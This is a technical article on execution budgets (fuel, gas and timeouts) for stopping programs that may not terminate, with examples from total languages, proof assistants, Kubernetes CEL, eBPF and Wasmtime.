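# Fuel, gas and timeouts: forcing programs to stop when termination cannot be proved

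## Total languages, and what a budget does instead

An execution budget limits how much of a resource, such as steps, priced operations or seconds, a program may use before the system running it stops it. Systems need budgets when they run code that nobody has proved will finish. Some programs run forever, no general method can identify them all, and often the only way to learn more about a particular run is to wait.

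This problem comes up all the time in program search and in smart contracts. Program search generates thousands of candidate programs by mutating old ones or enumerating new ones. An evaluator runs each candidate on a set of tasks and scores it, and the search keeps those that score well. Many candidates contain, by accident, a loop whose exit condition never comes true, and a single one of them would occupy the evaluator forever. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The computers that check the ledger must each run a call to the contract and arrive at the same result, so an endless loop would stall all of them. Anyone can upload a contract, so an attacker may write such a loop on purpose.

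A budget can take the form of fuel, gas or a wall-clock cutoff. Fuel is a number that an interpreter (a program that executes other programs) receives at the start and lowers as it works, stopping at zero. Gas is a budget from which each operation deducts an amount meant to reflect the resources it uses, so a write to permanent storage uses far more gas than an addition. A wall-clock cutoff limits elapsed real time, regardless of what the program does. The mechanism that keeps the count is called the meter. When the budget runs out, the run ends in a timeout, which is neither a result nor an error in the program, because the run might have finished one step later or never.

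Another remedy is to accept only programs that must stop. In a total language, every accepted program terminates on every input. People do use such languages, and a budget is best understood as a substitute for the guarantee they offer.

### The halting problem, and a way round it

The halting problem is to find a method that correctly decides, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. No such method exists, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose there were one, called `halts`. It could be used to write a second program, `contrary`, which takes the text of a program and uses `halts` to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. `contrary` loops forever if `halts` returns yes and stops if it returns no. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it therefore stops only if `halts` said it wouldn't, and runs forever only if `halts`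 said it would stop, so `halts` is wrong in either case.

The theorem concerns all programs at once. For a great many particular programs termination is easy to prove, and a total language is a set of rules that confines the programmer to some of those. The commonest rule is structural recursion: a function may call itself only on a piece of the argument it received. Agda's *Termination Checking*, from the manual of a language that doubles as a proof assistant, illustrates the rule with addition on natural numbers, where every number is either `zero` or the successor `suc n` of another number:

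```
plus zero    m = m
plus (suc n) m = suc (plus n m)
```

The second line calls `plus` again, but on `n`, which has one fewer `suc` than `suc n`. A number contains finitely many `suc`s, so the calls must eventually stop. The compiler can check this from the program's text, without running it. Some languages make the check optional. In Flix, a general-purpose language, a programmer can mark a single function with `@Terminates`. According to Flix's *Termination Checking*, the compiler then reports an error unless every recursive call receives a strict substructure of a parameter.

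A proof assistant cannot skip the termination check. In *Total Functional Programming*, Turner (2004) showed why with a definition that ordinary functional languages accept, `loop n = 1 + loop n`. Read as an equation, it gives `loop 0 = 1 + loop 0`. Subtracting `loop 0` from both sides gives 0 = 1, from which anything can be proved. The mistake is to treat `loop 0` as an integer when the computation never returns one.

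In Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq, the damage would be immediate, because there a proof is a program and the statement it proves is the program's type. *ImpCEvalFun*, a chapter of the Coq textbook *Software Foundations*, gives the one-line program that would wreck the system if Coq let it through:

```
Fixpoint loop_false (n : nat) : False := loop_false n.
```

The type `False` stands for a statement with no proof. If Rocq accepted a function `loop_false` that had return type `False` and only called itself, `loop_false 0` would count as a proof of `False`, even though the call would never return a value. Rocq therefore rejects every recursive definition whose termination it cannot verify.

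### What totality costs

Many programs that a checker cannot see to be terminating are harmless. A checker that always answers and never accepts a program that might run forever must reject some programs that would have stopped, because otherwise it would solve the halting problem. The standard example is quicksort, which splits a list into the elements below and above a chosen one and then sorts the two parts. The parts are shorter than the list, so the recursion ends. But they come from a filtering step and are not pieces of the original list, so a checker that looks only for structural recursion rejects the definition. A person can restate the algorithm or supply a proof that the lists get shorter, but a search that produces candidates by random mutation has nobody to do this.

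A total program can run forever, as a server should, as long as it produces each next piece of its output in finite time. Turner allows this by separating finite data from potentially infinite streams.

Rewriting does not always help, either. Some terminating programs have no equivalent in a given total language at all, and one of them is usually the language's own interpreter. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, give the classical argument in a few lines. Let every program have a code number, and suppose that a total function u could run them all, so that u(f, x), with f standing for the code of a program, is what that program returns on x. Define p(x) = u(x, x) + 1. This is a total function as well, so it has a code of its own, which may also go by the name p. Feeding p its own code gives

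p(p) = u(p, p) + 1 = p(p) + 1,

which is impossible. The same proof works inside any smaller class of total functions in which one can still write "+1". So a total language with ordinary arithmetic cannot contain its own interpreter, although that interpreter would always stop, given that every program it runs does.

People long thought this argument also ruled out self-interpreters for typed total languages. Then Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, constructed one for F-omega, a typed calculus in which every program terminates. The types let them avoid the argument. The definition of p uses x both as a program and as that program's input, and in F-omega, where the representation of a program carries the program's type, nothing guarantees that this passes the type checker.

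How much this achieves depends on what counts as an interpreter. Andrej Bauer replied on his blog, in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016), that Brown and Palsberg's conditions allow a self-interpreter for practically any total language that can encode numbers and pairs. He built one for System T, a very small total language, and admitted that he had abused the definition to do it. Ding and Zhang point out that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter recovers a program from its typed representation, so the type checking happens outside the interpreter. They ask instead for an interpreter that takes untyped code, checks the types itself and returns either the final value or a special value for "type error". They also assume a helper that joins the code of a program to an argument, which in practice is little more than pasting two pieces of text together. Under those conditions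 the contradiction comes back, and F-omega has no self-interpreter. This doesn't conflict with the earlier results, which rely on a looser definition.

An evaluator in a program search receives candidates as text or syntax trees and must handle malformed ones, so Ding and Zhang's conditions are the ones that apply. Its author can write it in a stronger language than the candidates use, or give it fuel. Greg Brown used fuel in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*. He knew of no program in a language of this kind that reduces the language's own expressions to their final form, and he implemented a fuelled one for System T.

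### Kleene's normal form

Fuel works here for a reason that the logician Stephen Kleene supplied in the 1930s, long before anyone needed it for engineering. His normal form theorem puts every computable function into one shape:

φₑ(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y))

Here e is the code of a program, x its input and φₑ(x) the output, if there is one. The number y encodes a complete record of a run, from the starting state to the halt. T(e, x, y) is true when y is a correct record of program e halting on input x. We can check this by going through the record line by line, making sure that each state follows from the one before and that the last is a halting state. This check always terminates, whatever e is. The symbol μy means "the least y such that", so evaluating the formula means trying y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the check succeeds. U then reads the output off the record, which also always terminates.

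Every part is therefore total except the open-ended search for y, which may never end. An equivalent version replaces the record with a step count n and tests whether program e halts on x within n steps, which we can decide by running e on x for n steps.

A budget keeps the check but limits the search. The system tries 0, 1, 2 and so on only up to some number B, and returns a timeout if it has found nothing by then. This makes the function total, and Rocq will accept it even when the programs it runs come from a language with endless loops. *ImpCEvalFun* uses this technique to write an interpreter for a small language with `while` loops. After Rocq rejects the straightforward version, the chapter adds a parameter that serves as "gas in its tank" (fuel, in the terms used here). Each recursive call gets a smaller value of that parameter, so the recursion is structural and Rocq accepts the definition.

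Nobody running a real system enumerates records one after another, of course. The interpreter just runs the program and counts.

### A program can be total and still never finish

It would be natural to think that a total language makes the budget unnecessary. The Ackermann function shows why it does not. It takes two natural numbers and has three rules:

A(0, n) = n + 1  
A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)  
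A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

Every call ends, because each recursive call either lowers the first number or leaves it the same and lowers the second, and no sequence of pairs can do that forever. Agda accepts the definition without changes.

The values start small. A(2, n) is 2n + 3, and A(3, n) is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3. A(4, 0) is 13, A(4, 1) is 65,533, and A(4, 2) is 2^65536 − 3, which has 19,729 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe, by the usual estimates, has about 80. A program that follows the three rules literally starts from 2, and each application of a rule raises the number it is working on by at most one, so it needs at least 2^65536 − 5 steps to compute A(4, 2). For an evaluator with a queue of candidates, that call is no different in practice from an endless loop.

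A type system can guarantee a limit on the number of evaluation steps as well as termination. *Strongly Bounded Termination with Applications to Security and Hardware Synthesis* (Reynolds, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) presents a small calculus in which an expression's type includes a number of steps within which evaluation must finish. If evaluating a function takes up to m steps, evaluating its argument takes up to p, and the function's type allows n steps for turning an argument into a result, then the application's bound is n + m + p + 1. For a choice between two branches, the rule takes the larger of the two bounds and adds the overhead. Reynolds and colleagues verified the theory in Coq. They intended it for uses such as compiling functional programs into circuits, where a guarantee of eventual termination is no use without a bound.

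Their calculus has functions, pairs, two-way choices and a unit value, with no recursion, and the number on a function's type is a constant. It therefore cannot express a function whose running time grows with the length of a list. Most program searches and most contracts need more than this, so practical systems tend to settle for a restricted language with a budget.

### CEL in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across clusters of machines, lets users write small rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL) that check configuration before the system accepts it. A rule might require the number of running copies of a service to lie between a minimum and a maximum. The API server, which handles every change to the cluster, evaluates these rules inside its own process, so a rule that hung would also disable a central part of the cluster.

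A CEL program cannot loop forever, because it is a single expression and can repeat work only through operations such as `all`, `exists` and `map`, which go once through a finite list. Nesting these operations still multiplies the work, so Kubernetes meters them as well. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a simple comparison counts as 1 unit and writing out a list starts at 40, while a regular-expression match counts as roughly the length of the pattern times the length of the text, the worst case for the matching library. The same expression on the same data always uses the same number of units, regardless of the hardware or how busy the machine is. In a version from March 2024, the *cel* package page on pkg.go.dev (2024) gives a limit of 1,000,000 units for one expression, or roughly a tenth of a second, and 10,000,000 for all the rules that apply to one custom resource, or roughly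 a second. A rule that compares every entry of a 10,000-entry list with every other entry needs about 100 million comparisons, ten times the larger limit.

While an expression runs, the server keeps a counter, and if the counter passes the limit, the server halts the evaluation and returns an error. For some kinds of resource, the server also estimates the worst case when somebody tries to save a rule, and refuses to store the rule if the estimate is too high. The worst case depends on how large the data could become, so a sensible rule over a list with no declared maximum length may be rejected. For this reason, Google (2023) advised rule authors on its open-source blog to declare a maximum size for every list, map and string. It added that rules rarely hit the runtime limit with the estimate in place. This can still happen, for example with a large resource that consists of one very long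 list.

This design is hard to fault. Someone who writes a bad rule usually finds out when saving it, and the runtime counter catches the bad rules that the estimate missed.

### eBPF in the Linux kernel

The second system, eBPF, has had more problems. It lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or record what the machine is doing. A component called the verifier examines each program before it may run. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), the verifier explores the paths through the program up to a maximum number of instructions, and rejects the program if it has not shown by then that every path terminates. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* gives that maximum as 1 million instructions, along with a separate limit of 4,096 instructions on the length of programs from unprivileged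 users. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) still gives the 1 million figure in September 2026.

This is also a budget, but it limits the verifier's work rather than the program's. A program with many branches can use up the million even if any single run of it would be short. According to the kernel documentation, the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it. A program can also pass and then run for a very long time. Raj Sahu gave an example in slides for the 2023 Linux Plumbers Conference, using `bpf_loop`, a kernel helper function that repeats a given function a fixed number of times. His program calls it for 1,000 rounds, each of which calls it again for 100,000 rounds, each of which prints a line. The verifier approved this program, which prints 100 million lines and runs inside the kernel for about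 two minutes. Sahu's thesis, *Re-thinking termination guarantee of eBPF*, concludes that the guarantee of termination does not protect a system against such programs.

Kernel developers have since been moving part of the protection to run time. They began with an instruction named `may_goto`. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, explained that it keeps a hidden count of a loop's iterations and forces an exit when the count passes a maximum. The maximum was 8,388,608. In March 2025 Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi replaced the counter with a clock on processors that support the change. His Linux kernel commit on timed `may_goto` allows a loop 250 milliseconds. In his benchmark, an empty loop ran about 590 million iterations in that time, while the old counter had stopped it after 3 milliseconds. The old limit was too tight for programs that wait in a loop for a lock. Guo (2026) proposed the same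 mechanism for the LoongArch processor family in a patch that June.

The 250-millisecond limit is approximate because the program reads the clock only once every 65,535 iterations, to save time. In the commit's code, the first reading only starts the timer, so a loop whose body takes 10 microseconds would run for about 1.3 seconds before the kernel detected that it had exceeded the limit. Dwivedi acknowledges in the commit message that loops can run over, and leaves a bound on the whole program's running time to later work on cancelling programs.

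The hard part is cancelling a running program. An evaluator can usually run a candidate in its own process and kill it, but an eBPF program may be holding a lock that the rest of the kernel is waiting for. Alden (2025) explains in *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs* that interrupting the program would leave that lock held. Alden reports a proposal by Juntong Deng to have the kernel record every resource a program acquires, so that it can release them all if it has to stop the program. A reader objected in the comments that releasing a lock halfway through an update can corrupt the data, which may well be worse than a slow program.

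Sahu's April 2025 proposal avoids the issue by letting the program finish. When a run takes too long, the kernel swaps in a stripped copy of the program in which expensive helper calls do nothing, so the run gets through the remaining code quickly and releases its locks along the way. A reviewer on the kernel mailing list (2025) pointed out that programs can call other programs, so somebody could chain 32 of them, let each one run up to the limit, and get 32 times the intended time. The reviewer also wanted to separate how to clean up after a stopped program from how to decide that it must stop. Chintamaneni's September 2025 version uses Linux's existing detector for unresponsive processors to decide when to stop a program. In the patch text, Sahu and Chintamaneni note that their method needs at least one free processor to carry it out.

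Research systems have gone further. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes a framework whose watchdog timer periodically checks for extensions that have run too long and terminates them. Rex postpones the termination while an extension is inside a kernel helper function, for the same reason that concerned Deng and Sahu, and its timer cannot interrupt extensions that run inside hardware interrupts. An earlier system, KFlex, inserts a possible stopping point at every backward jump in the code, so it can stop a loop on any pass.

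### What the number decides

A budget stops every run, provided that the meter counts all the work. Sahu's program ran for two minutes even though the verifier counted few instructions, because the program spent that time in a helper function whose work was not counted.

In exchange, the system no longer computes exactly what the program does. If a program's output on x is f(x) and the budget is B steps, the system returns f(x) when the run finishes within B steps and a timeout otherwise. If the program is deterministic and cannot read its own budget, raising B can turn timeouts into results but never changes an existing result. But for any B, some correct programs need B + 1 steps, and the system times out on them.

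No formula can compute, for every program and input, a budget large enough for every run that eventually stops. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running the program up to that budget and concluding that it would never stop if it hadn't by then. Someone therefore has to choose the budget, and that choice determines which correct programs are cut off. If the budget is a time limit, the result also depends on the speed of the machine. An eBPF loop that needs 300 milliseconds on one server is cut off there but finishes on a server twice as fast.

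## Writing an interpreter that takes fuel

An interpreter that takes fuel can be very short. The one below runs a language with five kinds of command: assignment, sequence, conditional, loop and function call. A program's memory is a table that maps variables to integers. Expressions such as `i - 1` contain no loops or calls, so evaluating them always terminates and needs no fuel.

The interpreter is a function called `run`. It takes a command, a memory `s` and an amount of fuel `n`, and returns one of these outcomes:

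- `Done`, with the memory that the command left behind
- `Stuck`, if the program did something meaningless, such as reading a variable that has no value
- `Timeout`, if the fuel ran out

### The five cases

The arrow notation in the code comes from Siek's *Type Safety in Three Easy Lemmas* (2013). A line `v ← e` evaluates `e` and, if there is a result, names it `v` and continues to the next line. If `e` produces `Stuck` or `Timeout` instead, the whole run ends with that outcome.

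```
run (x := a) s n                =  v ← value a s
                                   Done (s with x = v)

run (c1 ; c2) s n               =  s1 ← run c1 s n
                                   run c2 s1 n

run (if b then c1 else c2) s n  =  v ← value b s
                                   if v ≠ 0 then run c1 s n
                                   else run c2 s n
```

None of these cases lowers the fuel. They don't need to, because whenever `run` calls itself here, it passes on a shorter command than the one it received. A loop is different. One pass of `while b do c` consists of `c` followed by the very same loop, so nothing gets shorter. A function's body may also be longer than the call, and may call the function again. These two cases therefore use up a unit of fuel each time:

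```
run (while b do c) s n  =  v ← value b s
                           if v = 0 then Done s
                           else if n = 0 then Timeout
                           else run (c ; while b do c) s (n - 1)

run (x := f(a)) s n     =  v ← value a s
                           if n = 0 then Timeout
                           else s1 ← run (body of f) (arg = v) (n - 1)
                                r ← value result s1
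                                Done (s with x = r)
```

A function's body runs in a fresh memory that contains only its argument, `arg`, and must store its answer in the variable `result`. A call to an undefined function is stuck.

`run` always stops because each recursive call either lowers the fuel or keeps it the same and passes on a smaller command. The Ackermann function stops for the same reason.

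The interpreter in *ImpCEvalFun* lowers the fuel on every recursive call. Kumar and Myreen (2018), in *Clocked Definitions in HOL*, advise against this because it complicates later proofs. In their example, p and q are commands and `skip` is a command that does nothing, so (p ; skip) ; (skip ; q) should do the same as p ; q. If every call uses fuel, the first version nests more deeply and may time out where the second does not. A theorem that the two are equivalent must then assume that there are at least three units of fuel and that p and q each have the same outcome with one unit less as with two units less. If only loops use fuel, the two versions agree for every amount of fuel, with no conditions on p or q.

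### A loop with too little fuel and with enough

Suppose that `i` is 3 and `total` is 0, and `run` receives this loop, which adds up the numbers from 3 down to 1:

```
while i do (total := total + i ; i := i - 1)
```

The table shows the memory and the remaining fuel each time the interpreter tests the condition.

| Test | `i` | `total` | Fuel left, starting from 2 | Fuel left, starting from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
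| 1st | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2nd | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3rd | 1 | 5 | 0, so `Timeout` | 1 |
| 4th | 0 | 6 | | 0, and `Done` |

With two units, the run times out one pass before the end. With three, it finishes with a total of 6. The fuel is at zero by then, but `i` is zero too, so the loop needs no more. Three million units would have given the same answer. If `i` starts at −1, it moves further from zero with every pass, and the run times out however much fuel it starts with.

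### What more fuel can and cannot change

If `run` returns `Done` or `Stuck` with n units of fuel, it returns the same result with any larger amount. *Functional Big-step Semantics*, by Owens, Myreen and colleagues, proves this for a similar language using the HOL4 proof assistant.

The proof goes case by case and assumes that the claim holds for the calls that `run` makes to itself. An assignment ignores n. If a sequence finished, its first command did not time out, so that command has the same outcome with more fuel. If that outcome was `Stuck`, the sequence is still stuck. Otherwise the second command starts from the same memory and, by the same assumption, ends the same way. If a loop's condition was true at the start and the loop finished, n was at least 1 and the inner call finished with n − 1 units, so the inner call has the same outcome with more fuel. The argument for function calls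 is the same as for loops.

The proof works because a program cannot read n and no command turns a `Timeout` back into an ordinary result. If the language had a command for catching timeouts, a program could return 1 when it has too little fuel and 2 when it has enough.

A program terminates exactly when some amount of fuel suffices. This only says something if "terminates" has a meaning that doesn't mention fuel. The usual way to give it one is a set of rules, such as "if c1 turns memory s into s1, and c2 turns s1 into s2, then c1 ; c2 turns s into s2". A program terminates if somebody can derive its final memory from the rules in finitely many steps. A finished run of the interpreter provides such a derivation, because each case of `run` corresponds to one or two rules. Conversely, we can compute a sufficient amount of fuel from a derivation by working from the inside out. If c1 needs n1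 units and c2 needs n2, the sequence needs the larger of the two, since the surplus does no harm. Each loop pass or call adds one. (For this little language, that amounts to the step-count version of Kleene's normal form.)

*ImpCEvalFun* also uses this to prove that a program cannot have two different final memories. If it did, each would come from a run with some amount of fuel, and `run` would have to return both when given the larger amount.

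Finally, a program diverges, meaning that it runs forever, exactly when it times out with every amount of fuel. Owens and colleagues use this to define the meaning of a whole program. It terminates if it gives a normal result with some amount of fuel, diverges if it always times out, and crashes otherwise.

Siek defines divergence in the same way. A reader of his blog redid his proof in Coq and reported that the lemmas had constructive proofs but the main theorem, that a well-typed program either returns a constant or diverges, did not. A constructive proof of that theorem would contain a method for finding out which of the two happens, and that would solve the halting problem.

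### Why a timeout needs its own outcome

The first fuelled evaluator in *ImpCEvalFun* has no `Timeout`. When it runs out of fuel, it returns the empty memory, in which every variable is 0. *ImpCEvalFun* notes that the evaluator could just as well return the memory as it stood at that moment, since the answer is wrong either way.

With such an evaluator, the loop above would give a total of 0 with two units of fuel and 6 with three. More fuel would then change a finished result, and the proofs that assume it cannot would fail. Worse, in a program search, an endless loop would be scored as correct on any task whose answer is 0. The chapter's second version fixes this by returning either a memory or a separate value meaning that the fuel ran out.

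Two outcomes are enough there because programs in the textbook language cannot fail. In a language where they can, the evaluator must also distinguish failures from timeouts. A `Stuck` result is final, since more fuel would produce the same result, but a `Timeout` may be worth retrying with more fuel.

Iris, a framework for proving programs correct in Rocq, includes an experimental interpreter that makes this distinction for a language called HeapLang. A theorem guarantees that if the interpreter returns a value, the program can reach that value, and that if it returns `Stuck`, the program can get stuck. The theorem guarantees nothing about the program if the interpreter returns `OutOfFuel`.

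Even the first two guarantees cover only one of the program's possible runs. HeapLang may place new data at any free address, but the interpreter starts at address 1. A program that creates a piece of data and then reads address 1 therefore works in the interpreter but gets stuck in almost every other run.

### Depth fuel and step fuel

In `run`, both halves of a sequence receive the same n, so the second half starts with the full amount however much the first used. This kind of fuel therefore limits how deeply calls and loop passes nest, but limits their total number only very loosely. *ImpCEvalFun* warns readers not to mistake n for a step count.

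The difference can be enormous. Take a function that calls itself twice:

```
f:  if arg then (a := f(arg - 1) ; b := f(arg - 1) ; result := a + b)
    else result := 1
```

f(0) takes one call. For larger k, f(k) takes one call plus twice as many as f(k − 1), which comes to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. For k = 30 that is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647 calls. But they never nest more than 31 deep, so 31 units of fuel are enough for all of them. An interpreter that manages ten million calls a second would need about three and a half minutes. For f(60), 61 units are enough, and the same interpreter would need more than 7,000 years. Someone who set the fuel to 1,000 in the belief that it limited the number of steps would have no protection at all.

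The remedy is to thread the fuel through the run. `Done` now also reports how much is left, and the second half of a sequence gets only that:

```
run (c1 ; c2) s n  =  (s1, n1) ← run c1 s n
                      run c2 s1 n1
```

With this change, f(30) times out unless the budget is at least 2,147,483,647. Total work is also limited. Each unit allows one trip through a loop body or function body, so a run with n units executes at most about n + 1 times as many commands as the program text contains. The first fact about fuel still holds in a slightly different form. With k extra units the outcome is the same, and a run that finishes has k more units left over.

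Threading makes it harder to prove that the interpreter itself stops. For the sequence, the proof needs n1 to be no larger than n. This is obviously true, but it is a fact about `run`, and the proof assistant can't use such facts until it has accepted the definition. Kumar and Myreen solve this with a small wrapper that compares the returned fuel with the original amount and, if it is larger, resets it to that amount. The proof assistant then accepts the definition. Afterwards, they prove that the wrapper never changes the returned fuel and remove it from the equations. They used the technique for the 13 intermediate languages of CakeML, a verified compiler for a subset of Standard ML.

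An evaluator written in Python or C doesn't have this problem. A single counter that every loop pass and call lowers is already threaded fuel, and it is the simplest version to write. Unlike depth fuel, however, it doesn't separately limit how deeply calls nest. A function that calls itself endlessly can nest ten million calls on a budget of ten million, and an interpreter that handles calls by recursion, as `run` does, may exhaust its own stack before the budget runs out. Such an interpreter needs a step budget for time and a separate depth limit for the stack.

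### The interpreter as the definition of a language

An interpreter like `run` can serve as the official definition of a language, used in proofs about its programs and compilers. Owens and colleagues call this functional big-step semantics, and call the fuel a clock. They don't claim to have invented the approach, but they argue that it saves work. For a C-like `for` loop with a `break` statement, the traditional rules need six cases for runs that finish and two more for runs that don't, with much of the text repeated, while the interpreter needs only one case. Their proof that the first phase of a small compiler is correct took 18 lines with the interpreter and 43 with the rules.

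Fuel is useful in such proofs. If a compiler phase leaves the number of clock ticks unchanged, the old and new programs have the same outcome for every amount of fuel, including timeouts, so no separate proof is needed that an endless program stays endless. For programs that print while running forever, Owens and colleagues prove that adding fuel never alters what has already been printed, and they define the full output as the limit of the printed output as fuel increases. The approach does not suit concurrent programs, because the interpreter finishes one command before it starts the next.

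Fuel has also become common in proofs of type soundness, the theorem that a program that passes the type checker never gets stuck. With fuel, the theorem is that for every amount of fuel n, the interpreter returns either a value of the right type or a timeout. Because this holds for every n, the guarantee extends to programs that never finish. Owens and colleagues proved it for Core ML, a small functional language, in 200 lines. A proof without fuel took 330 lines and gave a weaker theorem that did not cover nonterminating programs.

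Nada Amin and Tiark Rompf developed the method further in 2017, and it is still in use. In *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala*, Bovel, Kunčak and Odersky (2026) add types such as "the even integers" to Scala and prove the core of the design sound in Rocq, using an interpreter that follows Amin and Rompf. The interpreter uses depth fuel, so a function, its argument and its body each receive the same amount, one less than the whole application had. This makes the inductions easy, but it leaves the proof without an overall step count, which proofs about recursive types commonly rely on. Bovel and colleagues instead count, inside the definition of a recursive type, how often the type has been unfolded, and require a value to satisfy the definition at every count.

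The conditions on types are ordinary Scala expressions, which may run forever. A condition that never returns counts as satisfied. The theorem therefore guarantees only that if a program finishes, its result has the stated type. A program that runs forever can have any type, even one with no values, but no running code can use its result because the program never returns one.

Kahn, Hoffmann and Li (2025) argue in *Big-Stop Semantics* that proofs can do without fuel. The fuel counter appears in every rule, and anyone who uses the rules has to prove that it doesn't affect the answer. They instead add one rule to the traditional ones that lets a run stop at any point, and a few more that pass the stop on to the surrounding program. A single extra rule is enough if the rules are rearranged. The resulting rules describe every finite beginning of a run, even if the run never ends. The three proved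 in Agda that these rules match a step-by-step definition of the same language.

This is persuasive as a point about proofs. But a rule that permits stopping anywhere does not determine where a particular run should stop. Anyone running untrusted programs needs that determined, so an evaluator would have to put the counter back.

### The delay monad

Another approach leaves the fuel out of the interpreter and puts the waiting into the result. The delay monad is a type for computations that may never finish. A value of this type is either `now x`, a computation that has ended with x, or `later d`, where d is the rest of the computation, and nothing works d out until somebody asks for it. The loop case becomes:

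```
run (while b do c) s  =  v ← value b s
                         if v = 0 then now s
                         else later (run (c ; while b do c) s)
```

The loop that adds 3, 2 and 1 now returns `later (later (later (now s)))`, where `total` is 6 in s. If `i` starts at −1, the result is an endless chain of `later`s. The definition is still total in the sense that a server can be, since it may run forever but each step finishes. A caller can set a budget by removing at most n `later`s and reporting a timeout if any remain. The `later`s of a second command come after those of the first, so the caller counts steps rather than depth.

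Danielsson's *Total Definitional Interpreters for Time and Space Complexity* uses this type to define a small functional language and prove a compiler for it correct. One advantage of the type is that it represents an endless run as a single object, which can carry an endless record of what happened, whereas a run with fuel produces only a finite piece of that record.

Danielsson uses this to answer an objection that Davide Ancona, Francesco Dagnino and Elena Zucca raised in 2017. A loop that allocates more memory on every pass will crash any real machine, yet a fuelled interpreter reports a timeout for every amount of fuel, as if the program would run forever. Danielsson has the interpreter record how much memory is in use as it runs, which lets him prove that no finite amount is enough for the loop.

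The disadvantage is that reasoning about infinite objects requires coinduction, a less familiar proof method. Two runs that end in the same answer after different numbers of `later`s are unequal, so proofs need a looser notion of equality that ignores this difference. Tools can also be an obstacle. Danielsson relied on a feature of Agda that he described in 2018 as experimental and buggy.

Philip Wadler faced the same choice when he wrote an evaluator for a textbook that teaches programming language theory in Agda. According to an email of July 2018 in the notes *PLFA agda exercises*, he considered the delay monad but decided that a step count was simpler and saved him from explaining coinduction. That seems right for most evaluators, because a caller who will cut the run off anyway gains little from a description of infinite runs.

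### When interpreter steps match machine steps

An evaluator may interpret candidate programs during a search and compile the winner for use. The interpreter's step count is then informative only if it has some fixed relation to the work the compiled program does.

Danielsson shows that the relation easily fails. His first interpreter counts one step per function application, while his virtual machine, which runs the compiled code, counts one step per instruction. His example is a faulty program that applies `true` to `true`, then `true` to the result, and so on, with n + 1 applications in all. The interpreter works from the inside out and crashes at the first application, having counted no steps. The compiled program first puts all the `true`s on its stack and takes n + 3 steps to crash, so no constant factor relates the two counts.

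His remedy is to add ticks to the interpreter where the machine does work that nothing had accounted for: at variables, constants, function definitions and the branches of conditionals. He then proves that for every program

interpreter steps ≤ machine steps ≤ 1 + 2 × interpreter steps.

The factor of 2 comes from function calls, where one tick must cover two instructions, entering the function and returning from it. For the faulty program, the new interpreter counts n + 2 steps, which is consistent with the result. The result also holds for programs that crash or never stop.

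Without this kind of care, the relation between fuel and steps can be hard to understand. William Young verified a compiler with fuelled interpreters in the late 1980s, and wrote that his counter bore "a rather complicated and unintuitive relation" to the number of steps. His function for converting source-level fuel into target-level fuel takes up more than two pages. Danielsson's bound applies to a simple compiler and an idealised machine, and he does not claim that the method would give precise figures for optimised machine code.

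The interpreter `run` has the same weakness as Danielsson's first one, because it uses one unit of fuel per loop pass, however long the body is. This is harmless for any one program, whose text has a fixed length, but it matters when many candidates compete under the same budget. A candidate that repeats its loop body ten times in each pass does ten times as much work per unit, and a search that selects for good scores within the budget will tend to find such programs. Using fuel for every command and expression removes most of that advantage. The evaluator then no longer guarantees that (p ; skip) ; (skip ; q) behaves like p ; q, but that property matters for writing proofs and the evaluator doesn't need it.

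## Choosing what to count and who keeps the count

An evaluator with its own interpreter can count steps. But many candidates run as compiled code or spend most of their time in a library or solver whose steps the interpreter cannot count, so the evaluator needs another measure. Some programs, especially theorem provers, keep a deterministic resource counter, which they increment at chosen points in their work. The operating system can report CPU time, the time that processors spend executing a program, and any clock can measure wall-clock time.

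The table compares these meters. "Native code" here means machine instructions that the evaluator has not altered, and a "blocked" process is one that is waiting, for example for a network reply.

| Meter | Do two machines agree on the outcome? | Cost in speed | Can it stop native code or a blocked process? | Does it track real cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter steps | Yes, with the same version, settings and inputs | High: in some measurements, up to 2–3 times slower than checking a deadline | Neither | Loosely, since a cheap step and an expensive one may count the same |
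| Deterministic resource counter | Usually, with the same build on the same platform | Low: an addition and a comparison at chosen points | Neither | Loosely, and for some inputs hardly at all |
| CPU time | No | Almost none | Native code, but not a blocked process | Closely for processor work, if the total includes child processes |
| Wall-clock time | No | Almost none from outside the program, about 10–14% if compiled code checks a deadline | Both, if another process can kill the program | Only roughly, since it includes waiting and delays caused by other programs |

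### Fuel in Wasmtime

Step counting also works for compiled programs if the compiler adds instructions that do the counting. WebAssembly is a portable instruction format into which compilers can translate C, Rust and many other languages. When Wasmtime turns WebAssembly into machine code, it can add instructions that use up fuel as the program runs.

According to Wasmtime's API documentation, fuel is off by default. Once the host (the program that has Wasmtime built in) turns it on, each run starts with none, so the host has to supply some first. When the fuel runs out, Wasmtime either ends the program with an error called a trap or pauses it and lets the host decide whether to continue. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, a guide for people writing hosts, says that the same program with the same fuel always stops at the same place, unless something else makes it behave differently.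 Its example gives each call of a Fibonacci function 10,000 units and raises the argument until a call runs out, which should happen at the same argument on a slow laptop and a fast server.

The documentation of Crabbox, a project that uses Wasmtime's fuel as a measurement, lists what has to stay fixed for two hosts to get the same count. The list includes the exact WebAssembly module, the Wasmtime version and its settings, the contents of any files, the clock, and the source of random numbers. A program that reads the time of day can take a different path on every run and so use a different amount of fuel.

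Most instructions use one unit of fuel and a few use none, however long they take on the processor. The host can instead set how much fuel each instruction uses, including an amount per byte for instructions that copy memory. It then faces the same problem as Ethereum, which has to choose how much gas each operation uses.

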